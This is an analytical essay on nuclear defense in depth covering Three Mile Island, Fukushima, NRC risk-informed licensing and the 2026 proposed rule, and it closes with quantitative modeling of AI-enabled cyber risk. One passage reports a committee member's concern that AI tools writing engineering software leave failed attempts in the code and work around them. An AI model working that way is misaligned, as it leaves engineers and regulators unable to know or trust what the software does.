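At Three Mile Island, the common cause was that the operators misunderstood what was happening. The accident began when the main pumps that removed heat from the reactor's cooling water stopped. The emergency pumps started, but valves that workers had left closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their water. Maintenance tags covered the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. The operators opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay alone probably did little harm.

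The stuck relief valve let water escape from the reactor, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps began adding water, as designed, but the operators misread a rising water level in one part of the system as a sign of too much water and throttled the pumps back. No instrument showed them how much water covered the core. They took about 2 hours and 20 minutes to realize that the reactor was losing water, and roughly half the core melted.

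The cooling system and the emergency pumps therefore failed together, although nothing was wrong with the pumps themselves. More pumps would not have helped, since the operators would presumably have throttled those too.

The containment held, even though its designers hadn't planned for a hydrogen burn. Hot cladding had reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned inside the building about ten hours into the accident and raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch. The building could withstand 60 because engineers had designed it for a burst pipe, so a margin sized for one event protected against another. The containment was not perfectly sealed, however. Pumps had moved radioactive water to a neighboring building, and some radioactive gas escaped from there.

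The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. But analysts at the time mostly modeled operators who failed to do something necessary, and gave much less attention to operators who turned down working equipment. Similar events had also occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, the plant whose lid later corroded, but the managers of Three Mile Island apparently missed their significance.

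### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the power grid. The three reactors that were running shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started. Up to this point, the layers worked as designed.

The plant's design allowed for a tsunami about 5.7 meters high. Less than an hour after the earthquake, the water reached about 14 to 15 meters, well above the ground on which the first four reactors stood. It stopped 12 of the 13 diesel generators and flooded the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling. It also flooded much of the switchgear, the equipment that distributes electricity around the plant, so even a working generator would have been hard to connect. Two of the reactors also lost their batteries, so their operators could not read most instruments or control many valves.

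Over the next few days, the cores of all three reactors melted. Their containments, which also needed cooling, overheated and leaked. Hydrogen exploded in the surrounding buildings. The flood disabled several lines of defense because they all needed electricity from equipment in its path, even though they would have looked independent on paper.

The last layer was evacuation, which can protect people's health without protecting their homes. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) write in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that the radiation did limited direct harm to health, but that contamination and the long displacement of residents did devastating economic, social and cultural damage.

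In 2008, the plant owner's own calculations suggested that a tsunami could exceed 15 meters at the site, but the company put off building defenses. Zheng and colleagues blame a "safety myth," the belief that a plant is safe if it complies with the deterministic rules. They say those rules failed to account for unlikely but severe natural hazards, and that Japan had been reluctant to make probabilistic risk assessment part of its regulations.

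Fukushima therefore supports only part of the argument for layers. The deterministic requirement left out the extreme event that defeated the design, and a PRA might have exposed the weakness. An analyst modeling tsunamis would have had to consider the effects of a wave higher than 5.7 meters, which could disable nearly everything at once. That analyst could still have got the frequency wrong. Japanese utilities now put the risk of core damage from particular earthquakes and tsunamis at between one in ten million and one in ten billion per year, far too low to check against experience.

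### When another layer makes things worse

The beta factor shows that extra layers may add little. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is mainly about guarding nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding redundancy can even make a system less safe, and gave three ways this can happen.

A new component can itself cause a failure. An additional guard might be the one who helps the thieves. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, and more bodyguards would not necessarily have made her safer. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Knight and Leveson note in a footnote that redundant hardware can lower a system's reliability because it adds parts that can fail.

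People may also take less care when they know that others are checking. Suppose an inspector working alone catches 90% of faulty welds. Two such inspectors working independently would miss 1 in 100. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 60%, together they miss 16 in 100, more than the 10 that one careful inspector would miss.

Finally, owners may use the added protection as a reason to take more risks. The NRC's 2018 guide permits this within limits, allowing a plant with enough defense in depth to take equipment out of service for short periods while the reactor is running. That is reasonable if somebody keeps track of the total risk.

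Regulators can become overconfident too. Nourbakhsh, a technical adviser to the NRC's reactor committee, writes in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that the agency historically imposed only a few direct requirements for coping with severe accidents because it assumed defense in depth made them so unlikely that the public didn't need protection from their consequences. Defense in depth, which is meant to avoid relying on any single layer, had thus become a reason to pay less attention to one of them, until Fukushima led the agency to reexamine the question.

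Sagan's argument is stronger against some layers than others. In the earlier example, going from two trains to three lowers the chance of total failure by about 9 in 100,000 demands. The plant is worse off with the third train if its wiring or connections are more likely than that to disable the other two. Going from one train to two lowers the chance by about 940 in 100,000, a hundred times as much, so the second train would have to do far more harm to be a mistake. His argument is a good reason to be suspicious of a third or fourth copy of something, but a much weaker reason to do without a first backup, or without a containment, which does a different job from the pumps.

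### Diversity and physical separation

The NRC's 2018 guide describes two ways to prevent common-cause failures. Engineers can act against the cause or against the "coupling factor," meaning whatever allows one cause to affect several components. At Browns Ferry, they could have addressed the cause by using a seal that doesn't burn and forbidding candles, and the coupling factor by running each safety system's cables through a separate room.

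Removing the coupling is more useful against accidents nobody has modeled than removing one trigger. Forbidding candles prevents only fires that start with candles, but separate rooms protect against fires however they start, and also against a burst pipe or a careless worker with a saw. Engineers still have to choose the right kind of separation, because two rooms in the same basement could both flood.

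Separation and diversity worked at one part of the Fukushima plant. The diesel generator that survived was cooled by air, so it didn't need the flooded seawater pumps, and it stood on higher ground with its switchgear above the water. Operators used it to cool the plant's other two reactors, which were beside it. The plant's other air-cooled generators couldn't supply power because the water had reached their switchgear, so diversity in the machines was not enough by itself.

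Using two different designs costs more than buying a second copy of one. Two kinds of pump need two sets of spare parts and two sets of instructions, which gives the staff more chances to make a mistake. The benefit is also uncertain. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Pumps with different designs may likewise share a flaw if their designers learned from the same textbooks.

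Not all layers can be completely independent. The NRC notes that a broken steam generator tube threatens more than one barrier at once, because it can let radioactive water bypass the containment. Some plants also rely on pressure inside the containment to keep their emergency pumps working. If the containment leaks during an accident, the pumps may fail, and the core may melt inside a building that can no longer hold in the radioactivity.

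These limits determine whether the layer at the hypothetical new reactor is worth buying. At $20 million, it pays for itself if no more than about 45% of the unforeseen causes would also disable it. Another copy of an existing pump in the same room probably wouldn't meet that test, but a containment, or a pump on higher ground with its own power supply, might. Nobody can measure the percentage, but engineers can compare candidate layers by listing what each one shares with the existing equipment, such as power, location, cooling water and maintenance staff.

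### Faults that layers hide

Even layers that share nothing can all be out of order at once if nobody notices when each one breaks. Favarò and Saleh (2014) argue in *Observability-in-Depth* that defense in depth can make this more likely.

A physical barrier hides what is behind it. When miners abandon part of a coal mine, they seal it off to protect the part still in use. Methane can then build up behind the seal to an explosive concentration, and miners cannot detect it without instruments there. An explosion of this kind killed 12 miners at the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006.

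Layers can also hide faults by working as intended. If a backup takes over smoothly, the plant runs as before and the people in charge have less reason to notice that they have lost a layer. A broken backup gives no sign until someone needs it. In 1996, staff at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania misread the fuel level in an emergency generator's tank for more than a month, and the level fell below the required minimum. The reactor didn't need the generator, so the low fuel had no effect on the reactor. At Davis-Besse, the reactor lid kept holding pressure while it corroded.

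A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a backup pump breaks down while idle once every ten years on average, and the only way to find out is to test it:

| How often staff test the pump | Chance that it is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| Every month | About 0.4% |
| Every year | About 5% |
| Never, ten years after installation | About 63% |

Two such pumps that nobody has tested in ten years have about a 40% chance of both being broken, even if their failures are independent. Neglecting the tests can therefore leave both pumps broken at once, much as a common cause would.

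Favarò and Saleh propose "observability-in-depth" as the remedy. Engineers would monitor the condition of every safety barrier and look for faults that have had no effect yet, and operators would be able to work out what those faults might lead to. The aim is to keep operators' estimate of the danger close to the actual danger, so that they have time to act.

Favarò and Saleh apply this to Three Mile Island, which the sociologist Charles Perrow had used as the model for his theory of "normal accidents." Perrow held that some accidents are inherent in complex, tightly connected systems and that nobody can prevent them. Favarò and Saleh agree that the operators had badly flawed information, but they see that as a fault engineers could have corrected. A reliable indicator on the relief valve and a gauge showing the water level over the core would probably have let the operators stop the accident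 early. Their explanation of that accident seems better than Perrow's, but it doesn't refute his theory in general, because instruments can fail too and a control room with many more of them may be harder to understand.

Inspection also depends on someone thinking of what to inspect, as the assumption about dry boric acid crystals at Davis-Besse showed. Testing can also damage the equipment it is meant to check. Zheng and colleagues mention that in the early 1980s, NRC requirements led US plants to start their cold diesel generators so often that the engines wore out early. An owner who tested the backup pump every day would find failures quickly but might cause more of them.

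## How US nuclear regulators combine the risk estimate with other requirements

A PRA captures only some of the dependencies among a plant's layers of protection, and it doesn't show whether those layers are being maintained. The NRC must still rule on each request to change one. An owner who wants to retire a pump, skip an inspection or run a reactor at higher power usually needs the agency to amend the plant's license. If the owner supports the request with a PRA, the staff can judge it by Regulatory Guide 1.174, the guide for license changes that the NRC revised in 2018. The guide describes a method that the staff accept. It isn't binding, so an owner may propose another method, but the owner must always justify the change.

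The method rests on five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner will monitor the effects afterwards.

A change must satisfy all five principles, so an excellent risk estimate can't make up for a missing layer of defense. Only the principle about small increases in risk comes with numbers. The NRC writes, "None of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself."

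### The acceptance regions

For the risk principle, the staff look at how much the change would raise the CDF and the LERF, and usually at the plant's totals as well:

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without requiring the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
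| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Doesn't normally consider it |

A request has to pass on both measures. At the invented plant, taking the steam-driven pump out of service more often would raise the CDF by 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the LERF by 4 × 10⁻⁷. Both increases fall in the middle row, and the plant's totals are low enough. If there are signs that a plant's total CDF is considerably higher than 10⁻⁴, the agency expects the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk, even when the requested increase is tiny.

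The largest increase in the middle row, 10⁻⁵, means one extra core-damage accident per 100,000 years at one reactor. If each of the roughly one hundred US reactors used that allowance once, the country would have about one extra accident per thousand years. The NRC therefore wants owners to track the cumulative effect of their changes.

The agency calls the boundaries between the rows "indicative values only" and has blurred them on purpose, because a PRA is too approximate to settle which side of a line a change is on. An owner slightly over a line can argue that the analysis was pessimistic or that the change has benefits the PRA doesn't count. The closer the result is to a line, the more evidence the staff want. The lines are firm only where an owner may approve certain changes without agency review, since no agency staff would be there to judge the result.

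The agency also suggests a way to deal with known gaps in a PRA. Suppose the invented plant has no earthquake model. Its owner could build one, or could choose a change that makes no difference in an earthquake, such as a longer repair time for a pump that an earthquake would disable anyway. With such a change, the missing model wouldn't affect the decision, but this approach works only for gaps the owner knows about.

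### The tests for margins and layers

To pass the margin test, the plant must still meet the applicable codes and standards, and its safety analysis must still meet the limits in its license. If the owner wants to revise a limit, the new one must leave enough room for uncertainty in the analysis and data. A change that raised the invented plant's calculated peak fuel temperature from 1,950 °F to 2,150 °F could pass, because the result would still be below the 2,200 °F limit.

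For defense in depth, the NRC counts the four lines of defense described earlier as layers, and the owner has to address seven considerations:

1. The four layers stay in reasonable balance.
2. The plant doesn't depend too much on inspections, procedures and training to make up for weaker equipment.
3. Redundancy, independence and diversity stay in proportion to how often the plant will need a system, how bad a failure would be, and how uncertain both are.
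4. Defenses against common-cause failure remain adequate.
5. Several barriers still separate the radioactive material from the public.
6. Defenses against human error remain sufficient.
7. The plant still meets the intent of its design criteria, the basic requirements it had to satisfy to get a license.

None of these considerations has a numerical threshold, and most depend on whether the change would "significantly" weaken something. The staff compare the changed plant with the plant as licensed, so they judge whether the change would reduce protection, not whether the original protection was adequate. Plants licensed under Part 52, a newer set of rules, also have a fixed requirement that the containment should stay reliably leaktight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents, whatever the calculated large early release frequency (LERF).

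The consideration about redundancy can miss risks that the PRA omits. To satisfy it, the owner has to show that any loss of redundancy, independence or diversity doesn't significantly increase risk, and would naturally use the PRA to do so. If the PRA omits smoke, it will show no increase when the owner removes a smoke barrier. The rule against relying on PRA results alone partly guards against this. The NRC also wants a separate qualitative review of common-cause failures, because PRAs model only some of them.

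### A change that passes on the numbers

The invented plant's backup injection system, which is there for leaks in a cooling pipe, fails 5 times in 100. It is old and costly to maintain, so the owner asks to retire it. In its place, operators would tow a portable pump to the building, connect the hoses and start it by hand. From drills, the analysts estimate that a crew would fail 6 times in 100. With the same leak frequency and main-pump failure rate as before, the CDF would rise by

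0.01 × 0.02 × (0.06 − 0.05) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The LERF would rise by 2 × 10⁻⁷, to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Both increases are in the middle row, and both totals are well under their limits. Suppose also that the main pumps satisfy the single-failure criterion by themselves and that the portable pump can deliver enough water, so the change breaks no rule and the fuel stays within its limits.

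The staff would have good grounds under the guide to refuse the change, although a regulator who looked only at risk would approve it. The NRC writes that a plant may be relying too much on a program when the program replaces an engineered way of performing a safety function, and here a crew with a trailer replaces an installed system. The change also makes the plant depend on a new human task, and drills are weak evidence of how reliably people would do it in a real emergency.

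The estimate of 6 in 100 assumes that the crew can reach the connection. If steam from the leak fills that part of the building, they might fail half the time. The leak would then cause core damage at a rate of 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 10⁻⁴ per year, bringing the plant's total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, four times what it was before the change. If the analysts had estimated 4 failures in 100 instead of 6, the CDF would have fallen by 2 × 10⁻⁶. The change would then have satisfied the risk principle outright, but the same objection would have applied.

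A portable pump on high ground, with its own engine, would add diversity because it would survive a flood or power failure that stopped everything in the building. That is a reason to add the pump while keeping the old system. The owner could also use the pump for a few weeks while repairing the old system, since the NRC accepts measures of this kind for temporary conditions.

### Pumps that need a sealed containment

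Real decisions are less tidy. One concerned the plants mentioned earlier, whose emergency pumps need pressure in the containment to work. After a pipe break, these pumps draw hot water from the bottom of the containment. If the pressure at a pump's inlet is too low, the water boils there, and the bubbles can reduce the flow or damage the pump.

Suppose the water is at 200 °F, so it boils if the pressure falls to 11.5 pounds per square inch. Ordinary air pressure is 14.7 pounds per square inch, which leaves a margin of 3.2, equivalent to a column of water about 7.7 feet high. The water stands 12 feet above the pump, and friction in the pipes uses up 4 feet, so the pump has 15.7 feet available. If it needs 20 feet, it is short by 4.3 feet, or about 1.8 pounds per square inch. Steam from the broken pipe raises the pressure in a sealed containment by much more than that, but if the containment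 leaks, the extra pressure escapes and the pump may fail.

In 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission advised designers not to count on this pressure. Its successor later allowed some owners to do so, and the issue became more important as owners sought to raise their reactors' power, because higher power makes the water hotter after an accident. The advisory committee was uneasy about the practice. The staff took the matter to the commissioners in SECY-11-0014, and in March 2011 the commissioners let the practice continue.

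The invented plant illustrates what each side had in mind. If a containment valve has been left open one time in a thousand, and the two injection systems don't need containment pressure to work, pipe leaks cause core damage with the containment open at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 10⁻⁸ per year. If both systems need the pressure, the open valve alone disables them, and the rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵ per year. That is a thousand times higher, and every one of these accidents would release radioactivity.

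But a small leak may not heat the water enough to matter. If only the largest pipe breaks heat it enough, and those happen once in 100,000 years, the rate falls back to 10⁻⁸. By this calculation, the practice is harmless. The objection is that prevention and containment, which should be separate layers, now depend on the same valve, and that the calculation is only as accurate as the estimate for pipe breaks.

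In the same decision, the commissioners told their staff to rewrite the guidance on defense in depth in precise language, so that everyone would interpret it the same way. That instruction partly led to the current form of the seven considerations. In the guide, the NRC now lists relying on containment pressure as one of the things that challenge several barriers at once.

### The NuScale valve

The American company NuScale Power designed a small reactor that can cool itself in an accident without pumps. Valves open to let steam flow from the reactor into a surrounding steel vessel, where it condenses on the cold wall and the water runs back toward the core. If these valves opened by mistake at full pressure, they would cause an accident, so NuScale fitted each one with a small block valve that keeps it shut until the pressure has dropped.

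Under a strict reading of the single-failure criterion, NuScale would have had to show that the reactor could cope if one of the block valves failed to do this. The company disagreed, and the staff asked the commissioners to settle the question. In July 2019, the commissioners decided that the staff did not have to assume that failure. They based this partly on risk, finding the approach consistent with the agency's safety goals and the numerical targets based on them. They also told the staff to apply risk-informed principles in any licensing decision where strict use of a deterministic criterion wasn't necessary for adequate protection of the public.

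Invented figures illustrate the case for the decision. If an unwanted signal to open arrives once in 100 years and a block valve fails once in 1,000 demands, the two coincide once in 100,000 years, and the reactor would still have its other ways to keep the core covered. A second block valve in each position would add parts that could stick and keep the main valve shut when it was needed. The case against the decision is that the reliability of a new kind of valve has to come from tests and analysis, without years of service in reactors to check it. The single-failure criterion was useful in this situation because it doesn't require anyone to know how reliable a part is.

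In both decisions, the commissioners allowed an exception to the traditional requirement, so the guide's five principles do not mean that defense in depth always takes priority. The commissioners can weigh a layer of protection against the risk estimate, and they have sometimes given the estimate more weight.

### The refusal to define how much is enough

The Fukushima accident began four days before the commissioners' decision on containment pressure. In July 2011, a task force of senior NRC staff reported on the accident's lessons for the agency. The task force described the existing requirements as a patchwork, assembled as problems came to light, and its first recommendation was a coherent framework that balanced defense in depth with risk considerations.

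George Apostolakis, the most outspoken rationalist in the debate of 1999 and 2000, had become an NRC commissioner and led a group that proposed such a framework in a 2012 report, NUREG-2150. The group wanted the agency to make decisions the same way for everything it regulates, from reactors to radioactive materials in hospitals. Regulators would require barriers and controls suited to the hazard and its uncertainties, each with enough margin, and would then check that the risk would be acceptably low if some of them failed. For reactors, the group also proposed a formal category for accidents beyond those the plant was designed to handle.

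In March 2016, according to the industry's account in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, the commissioners told the agency not to develop a formal, agency-wide definition of defense in depth or criteria for judging when there is enough. They told the staff to continue clarifying the guide for license changes.

The agency's refusal to set a single set of criteria for defense in depth has some merit. A hospital's radiation source and a power reactor need very different protection, so the same criteria would be either too vague to use or too strict for one of them. Owners may also do only what the criteria require. But critics had long complained that nobody could say how much defense in depth was enough, and they still had no answer. The staff also had instructions to be precise about a concept that the agency had chosen not to define precisely.

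That tension appeared when the staff published a draft of the revised guide in 2017. The draft called the seven items "factors," and the trade association NEI objected that this might be too prescriptive after the 2016 decision. The NRC changed the word to "considerations." NEI also asked the agency to delete the seventh, arguing that nobody had defined the "intent" of a design criterion and that the rules already covered the criteria. The agency kept it because it wanted owners to think about a criterion's purpose as well as comply with the rule. NEI also asked whether small effects on several considerations could together be significant, and the final guide states that they can.

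### Part 53 and the executive order

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is for plants cooled by ordinary water. The NRC has since written Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Developers who use Part 53 rely heavily on a PRA to help decide which accidents matter and which equipment needs the strictest treatment. But its section on defense in depth, 10 CFR 53.250, includes a deterministic requirement that developers not rely exclusively on a single feature to meet the safety criteria. For example, the developer of a gas-cooled reactor could not base its whole safety case on the fuel particles, however well they performed in the PRA.

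The rule resembles the compromise that Apostolakis and his colleagues proposed in 1999, which sets a structuralist minimum at the top level and uses the PRA to settle the details. The minimum is low, because a second feature is enough to satisfy the ban on relying on a single one. Whether the second would still work after the first had failed is left to the rest of the analysis.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, including by adopting, where feasible, "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks." The order also affected the outside review of the agency's work. In the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the committee's chairman, Gregory Halnon, explained that since the order the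 committee had focused on the activities needed to carry out its statutory duties.

The main result for existing types of license is the reactor licensing rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026. It has 17 provisions, and the staff published 22 draft guides with it. The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, before discounting. The public had 45 days to comment, and in July the staff planned to publish a final version near the end of the year.

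### Frequency thresholds for accidents

The proposal would sort the events that can start an accident by estimated frequency. Until now, designers have mostly worked from a list that the agency drew up with large water-cooled reactors in mind. The draft guide, as the advisory committee describes it in ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), would set these thresholds:

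| Frequency of the event per reactor-year | Category | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design basis event | Show with traditional pessimistic methods that safety-grade equipment copes |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Beyond design basis event | Analyze it realistically, counting other equipment that still works; address defense in depth, margins and cliff edges |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | Nothing, unless another regulation requires it |

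Applicants would sort the first two kinds of event by the upper end of the uncertainty range, not the average. If the best estimate for a flood at the invented plant were 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year but the upper end of its range were 2 × 10⁻⁴, the flood would count as a design basis event. Uncertainty about an event would therefore make its treatment stricter, which is an improvement on comparing averages. The duty to look for cliff edges would also make applicants consider a flood slightly higher than the wall.

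The weak point is the lowest frequency cutoff, because estimates that low can't be checked against operating experience. An event with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year would occur about once in 10,000 years across a hundred reactors. The NRC acknowledges that its definitions could remove some events from consideration. Events that nobody has listed are in none of the three rows, so other requirements have to protect against them. The agency would keep one of the most important of these, an evaluation that assumes a substantial release of radioactive material from the fuel, regardless of how likely that is.

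The ACRS called the approach viable but found a gap in how it treats defense in depth. The draft guide states that a plant complying with the traditional licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, inherently has adequate defense in depth. The committee agrees for large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC wrote the rules for those reactors and added to the rules as experience exposed weaknesses. It doubts that this is true of reactors with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history. Developers of such reactors who use the method developed jointly by the industry and the NRC already assess defense in depth separately. The committee thinks the other developers would seem to need to do so too.

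### Changes that owners approve themselves

Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, owners can make some changes without asking the agency, provided the changes don't cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of accidents or equipment failures. When the commissioners last rewrote that test, in 1999, they did not let owners use PRA results to meet it. The proposal would allow this if a change added less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the CDF and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the LERF, and if the total CDF stayed below 10⁻⁴ and the total LERF below 10⁻⁵.

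These increases are half the size of those classified as very small in the guide for license changes. Charles Moulton of the NRC's staff listed further conditions at the July meeting. The PRA would have to cover all the relevant hazards, and the agency would need to have accepted each hazard model in an earlier application. Owners couldn't use the results while relevant findings from reviews of the PRA were open. They would also have to document that the plant kept its defense in depth and its margins.

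Still, the owner would decide whether that last condition was met. In the portable pump example, if the analysts had estimated that crews would fail 5.2 times in 100, the CDF would rise by 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the LERF by 4 × 10⁻⁸, both within the proposed limits. Retiring an injection system would probably need an amendment anyway, because the license is likely to specify it. For equipment that the license doesn't mention, an owner who judged that a procedure was a good enough substitute could go ahead. Even with such small limits, the invented plant could also make many changes, about 140 on the numbers alone, before its CDF reached 10⁻⁴.

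The ACRS noted that the draft guidance covers the PRA in detail but gives little detail on how owners should judge layers of defense and safety margins. Owners would have to document and justify that both are maintained, which takes considerable judgment. At present, NRC staff check that judgment when they review a request. The 2016 decision to leave "enough" undefined matters most here, because it did less harm while the NRC's own reviewers decided what was enough.

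The proposal would also let owners change some of their calculation methods without a review, if the agency had approved their program for testing models. Kevin Heller of the staff described this as a move from reviewing results to reviewing the credibility of the models behind them. In 1999, the commissioners had restricted such changes to monitor margins, since a new method can increase the calculated room under a limit, as it did at the invented plant.

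Scott Palmtag, a member of the committee, worried that small changes would get "pushed under the rug" if the agency looked only at the CDF. He pointed out that engineers put a lot of work into calculating how close the fuel is to overheating in normal operation, and that a slight change in that margin would never show up in the CDF. Heller replied that the program for testing models isn't necessarily tied to the CDF. Palmtag's point holds for the other half of the proposal, which would use the risk numbers directly.

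Another member, Robert Martin, was uneasy about the timing. AI tools now write some engineering software, he said, and they tend to leave failed attempts in the code and work around them, so people may no longer know what a program contains. A judgment about risk would rest on the record of past software, which people wrote. Heller agreed that AI-written code called for extra caution but thought many methods developed by people could safely use the new process. A third member, Craig Harrington, noted that the agency could require safeguards when it approved each owner's program.

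### Alternatives to the prescriptive rules

Two new sections, 10 CFR 50.220 and 52.220, would let owners and applicants propose their own criteria in place of prescriptive ones and depart from the general design criteria, the NRC's basic requirements for reactors, without an exemption. One general design criterion now requires designers to analyze what happens if a control rod shoots out of the core or drops. The NRC would let owners and applicants propose a different accident for testing the systems that control the chain reaction.

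The staff argue that this is stricter than it sounds. To get an exemption today, an owner has to show no undue risk. John Hughey of the staff gave the example of an owner who can't find parts for an obsolete system and says the plant is safe enough without it. The agency may agree, even though the plant was safer with the system. Under the new sections, the owner would have to show the same level of safety as before. Halnon observed that both standards are judgment calls, and Hughey agreed.

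Walter Kirchner, also on the committee, asked how much evidence the staff would require. He had seen developers claim a functional containment by citing the agency's policy paper on the idea, without making a technical case that it would work in their reactor. Hughey said the regulation would list what a justification must contain, which the exemption process doesn't necessarily do. The rule would still require adequate defense in depth and sufficient margins.

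The proposal takes a different and in one respect more cautious approach to choosing a site. Applicants would assume that a severe external event such as an earthquake had caused equipment to fail throughout the plant, and would calculate the radiation dose at the edge of the site. Reactors with a dose below 25 rem would face less demanding requirements. Because nobody would have to estimate how likely the failures are, a missing scenario would affect the result less. Robert Budnitz reasoned the same way about low-level waste in 2000.

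The calculation still has to include the worst case. The ACRS pointed out that the draft guidance covers loss of cooling but is unclear about a surge in the chain reaction that the control rods fail to stop. In some very small reactors, such a surge could do much more harm than a loss of cooling. The proposal would also let developers build in more densely populated areas if a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justified it, which would weaken the protection provided by distance, the oldest layer of defense.

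### Too rigid or too loose

Supporters of the proposal think the present rules are still too deterministic. Mike Franovich, an NRC executive responsible for it, told the committee that applicants and staff lose a great deal of time debating whether a design needs exemptions from rules that don't fit it. Jon Facemire of NEI called the package a "monumental effort" and its thresholds reasonable. Their best argument is that a rule that responds to a weakness in water-cooled plants may protect nobody at a new reactor with a different coolant, and effort spent on it can't go toward that reactor's own weaknesses.

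Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, spoke against the proposal at the same meeting, though he stressed that he had not had enough time to study it. He said that public confidence depends on uniform standards that leave little to the staff's discretion, and that safety needs "some deterministic core." He thought the agency was pushing PRA beyond what the state of the art supports and overriding objections that had held back such uses for years, and he expected chaos to result.

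Lyman is right that the change would make regulators rely less on rules and more on judgment, which is much harder for outsiders to check than compliance with a rule. But regulators already used judgment when they wrote the deterministic rules, and they have used it for every license change under the 2018 guide. The proposal keeps the formal requirement for layers and margins nearly everywhere, but it would change who decides whether a plant meets that requirement and how much that person has to prove.

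The ACRS supports the rule "at a high level" but warns of risks on either side, including that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally create new vulnerabilities. It also thinks the speed and breadth of the work may have left contradictions, which the staff should look for before making the rule final. It recommends that when the first owners use their new freedom to approve their own changes, the agency's inspectors concentrate on how those owners assessed their margins and defense in depth, and that the staff be ready to rewrite the guidance if the assessments are poor.

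## Numerical risk estimates for AI and the weight rules give them

The argument over the NRC's 2026 proposal is about how far to trust a kind of calculation that nuclear engineers have worked on since 1975. Numerical estimates of the harm AI might do are much newer. Developers mostly test what an AI model can do, such as which hacking tasks it completes, rather than calculate how much damage is likely to follow.

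SaferAI, a research organization, has tried to do that calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a general method that borrows heavily from nuclear PRA. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies that method to AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and governments.

### From an attack to a sum of money

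The method has six steps. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each into parts, and estimate its risk without AI. They then pick tests that indicate how capable an AI model is, estimate how much a model at each level of capability would change the parts, and combine the results into a figure for annual damage in dollars.

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories in the method paper allow 560 combinations. The cyber study modeled nine, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable governments stealing secrets. Murray and colleagues favored attacks that were already common and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attacker.

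Each scenario has four main parts. In an invented ransomware scenario, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, they might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attacks per group per year | 40 | 50 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $216 million |

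None of the four parts rises by more than a quarter, but the expected damage more than doubles because the increases multiply.

The chance of success comes from a chain of steps, like the failure of successive safety systems in a PRA. Suppose the criminals get into the company's network in half of their attempts, spread through it in 40% of those cases, and lock the files in a quarter of the cases where they spread. The chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. Murray and colleagues took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics, and asked for the probability of each step given that the one before it had succeeded.

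Some steps can succeed in more than one way. If the criminals can get in with a stolen password or through a flaw in the company's software, and each route independently works 30% of the time, they get in 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the time. Analysts normally add a "leak" term for routes that aren't in the diagram. A leak of 10% would raise the figure to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 56%.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't included every route, but they set the leak to zero to keep their first version simple. Zero is a guess, as any other value would have been, and it means that an unlisted route counts as impossible, just as the smoke did in the invented plant's PRA.

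### Where the probabilities come from

The researchers estimated the risk without AI from crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, and an expert reviewed each scenario. To test the review process, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

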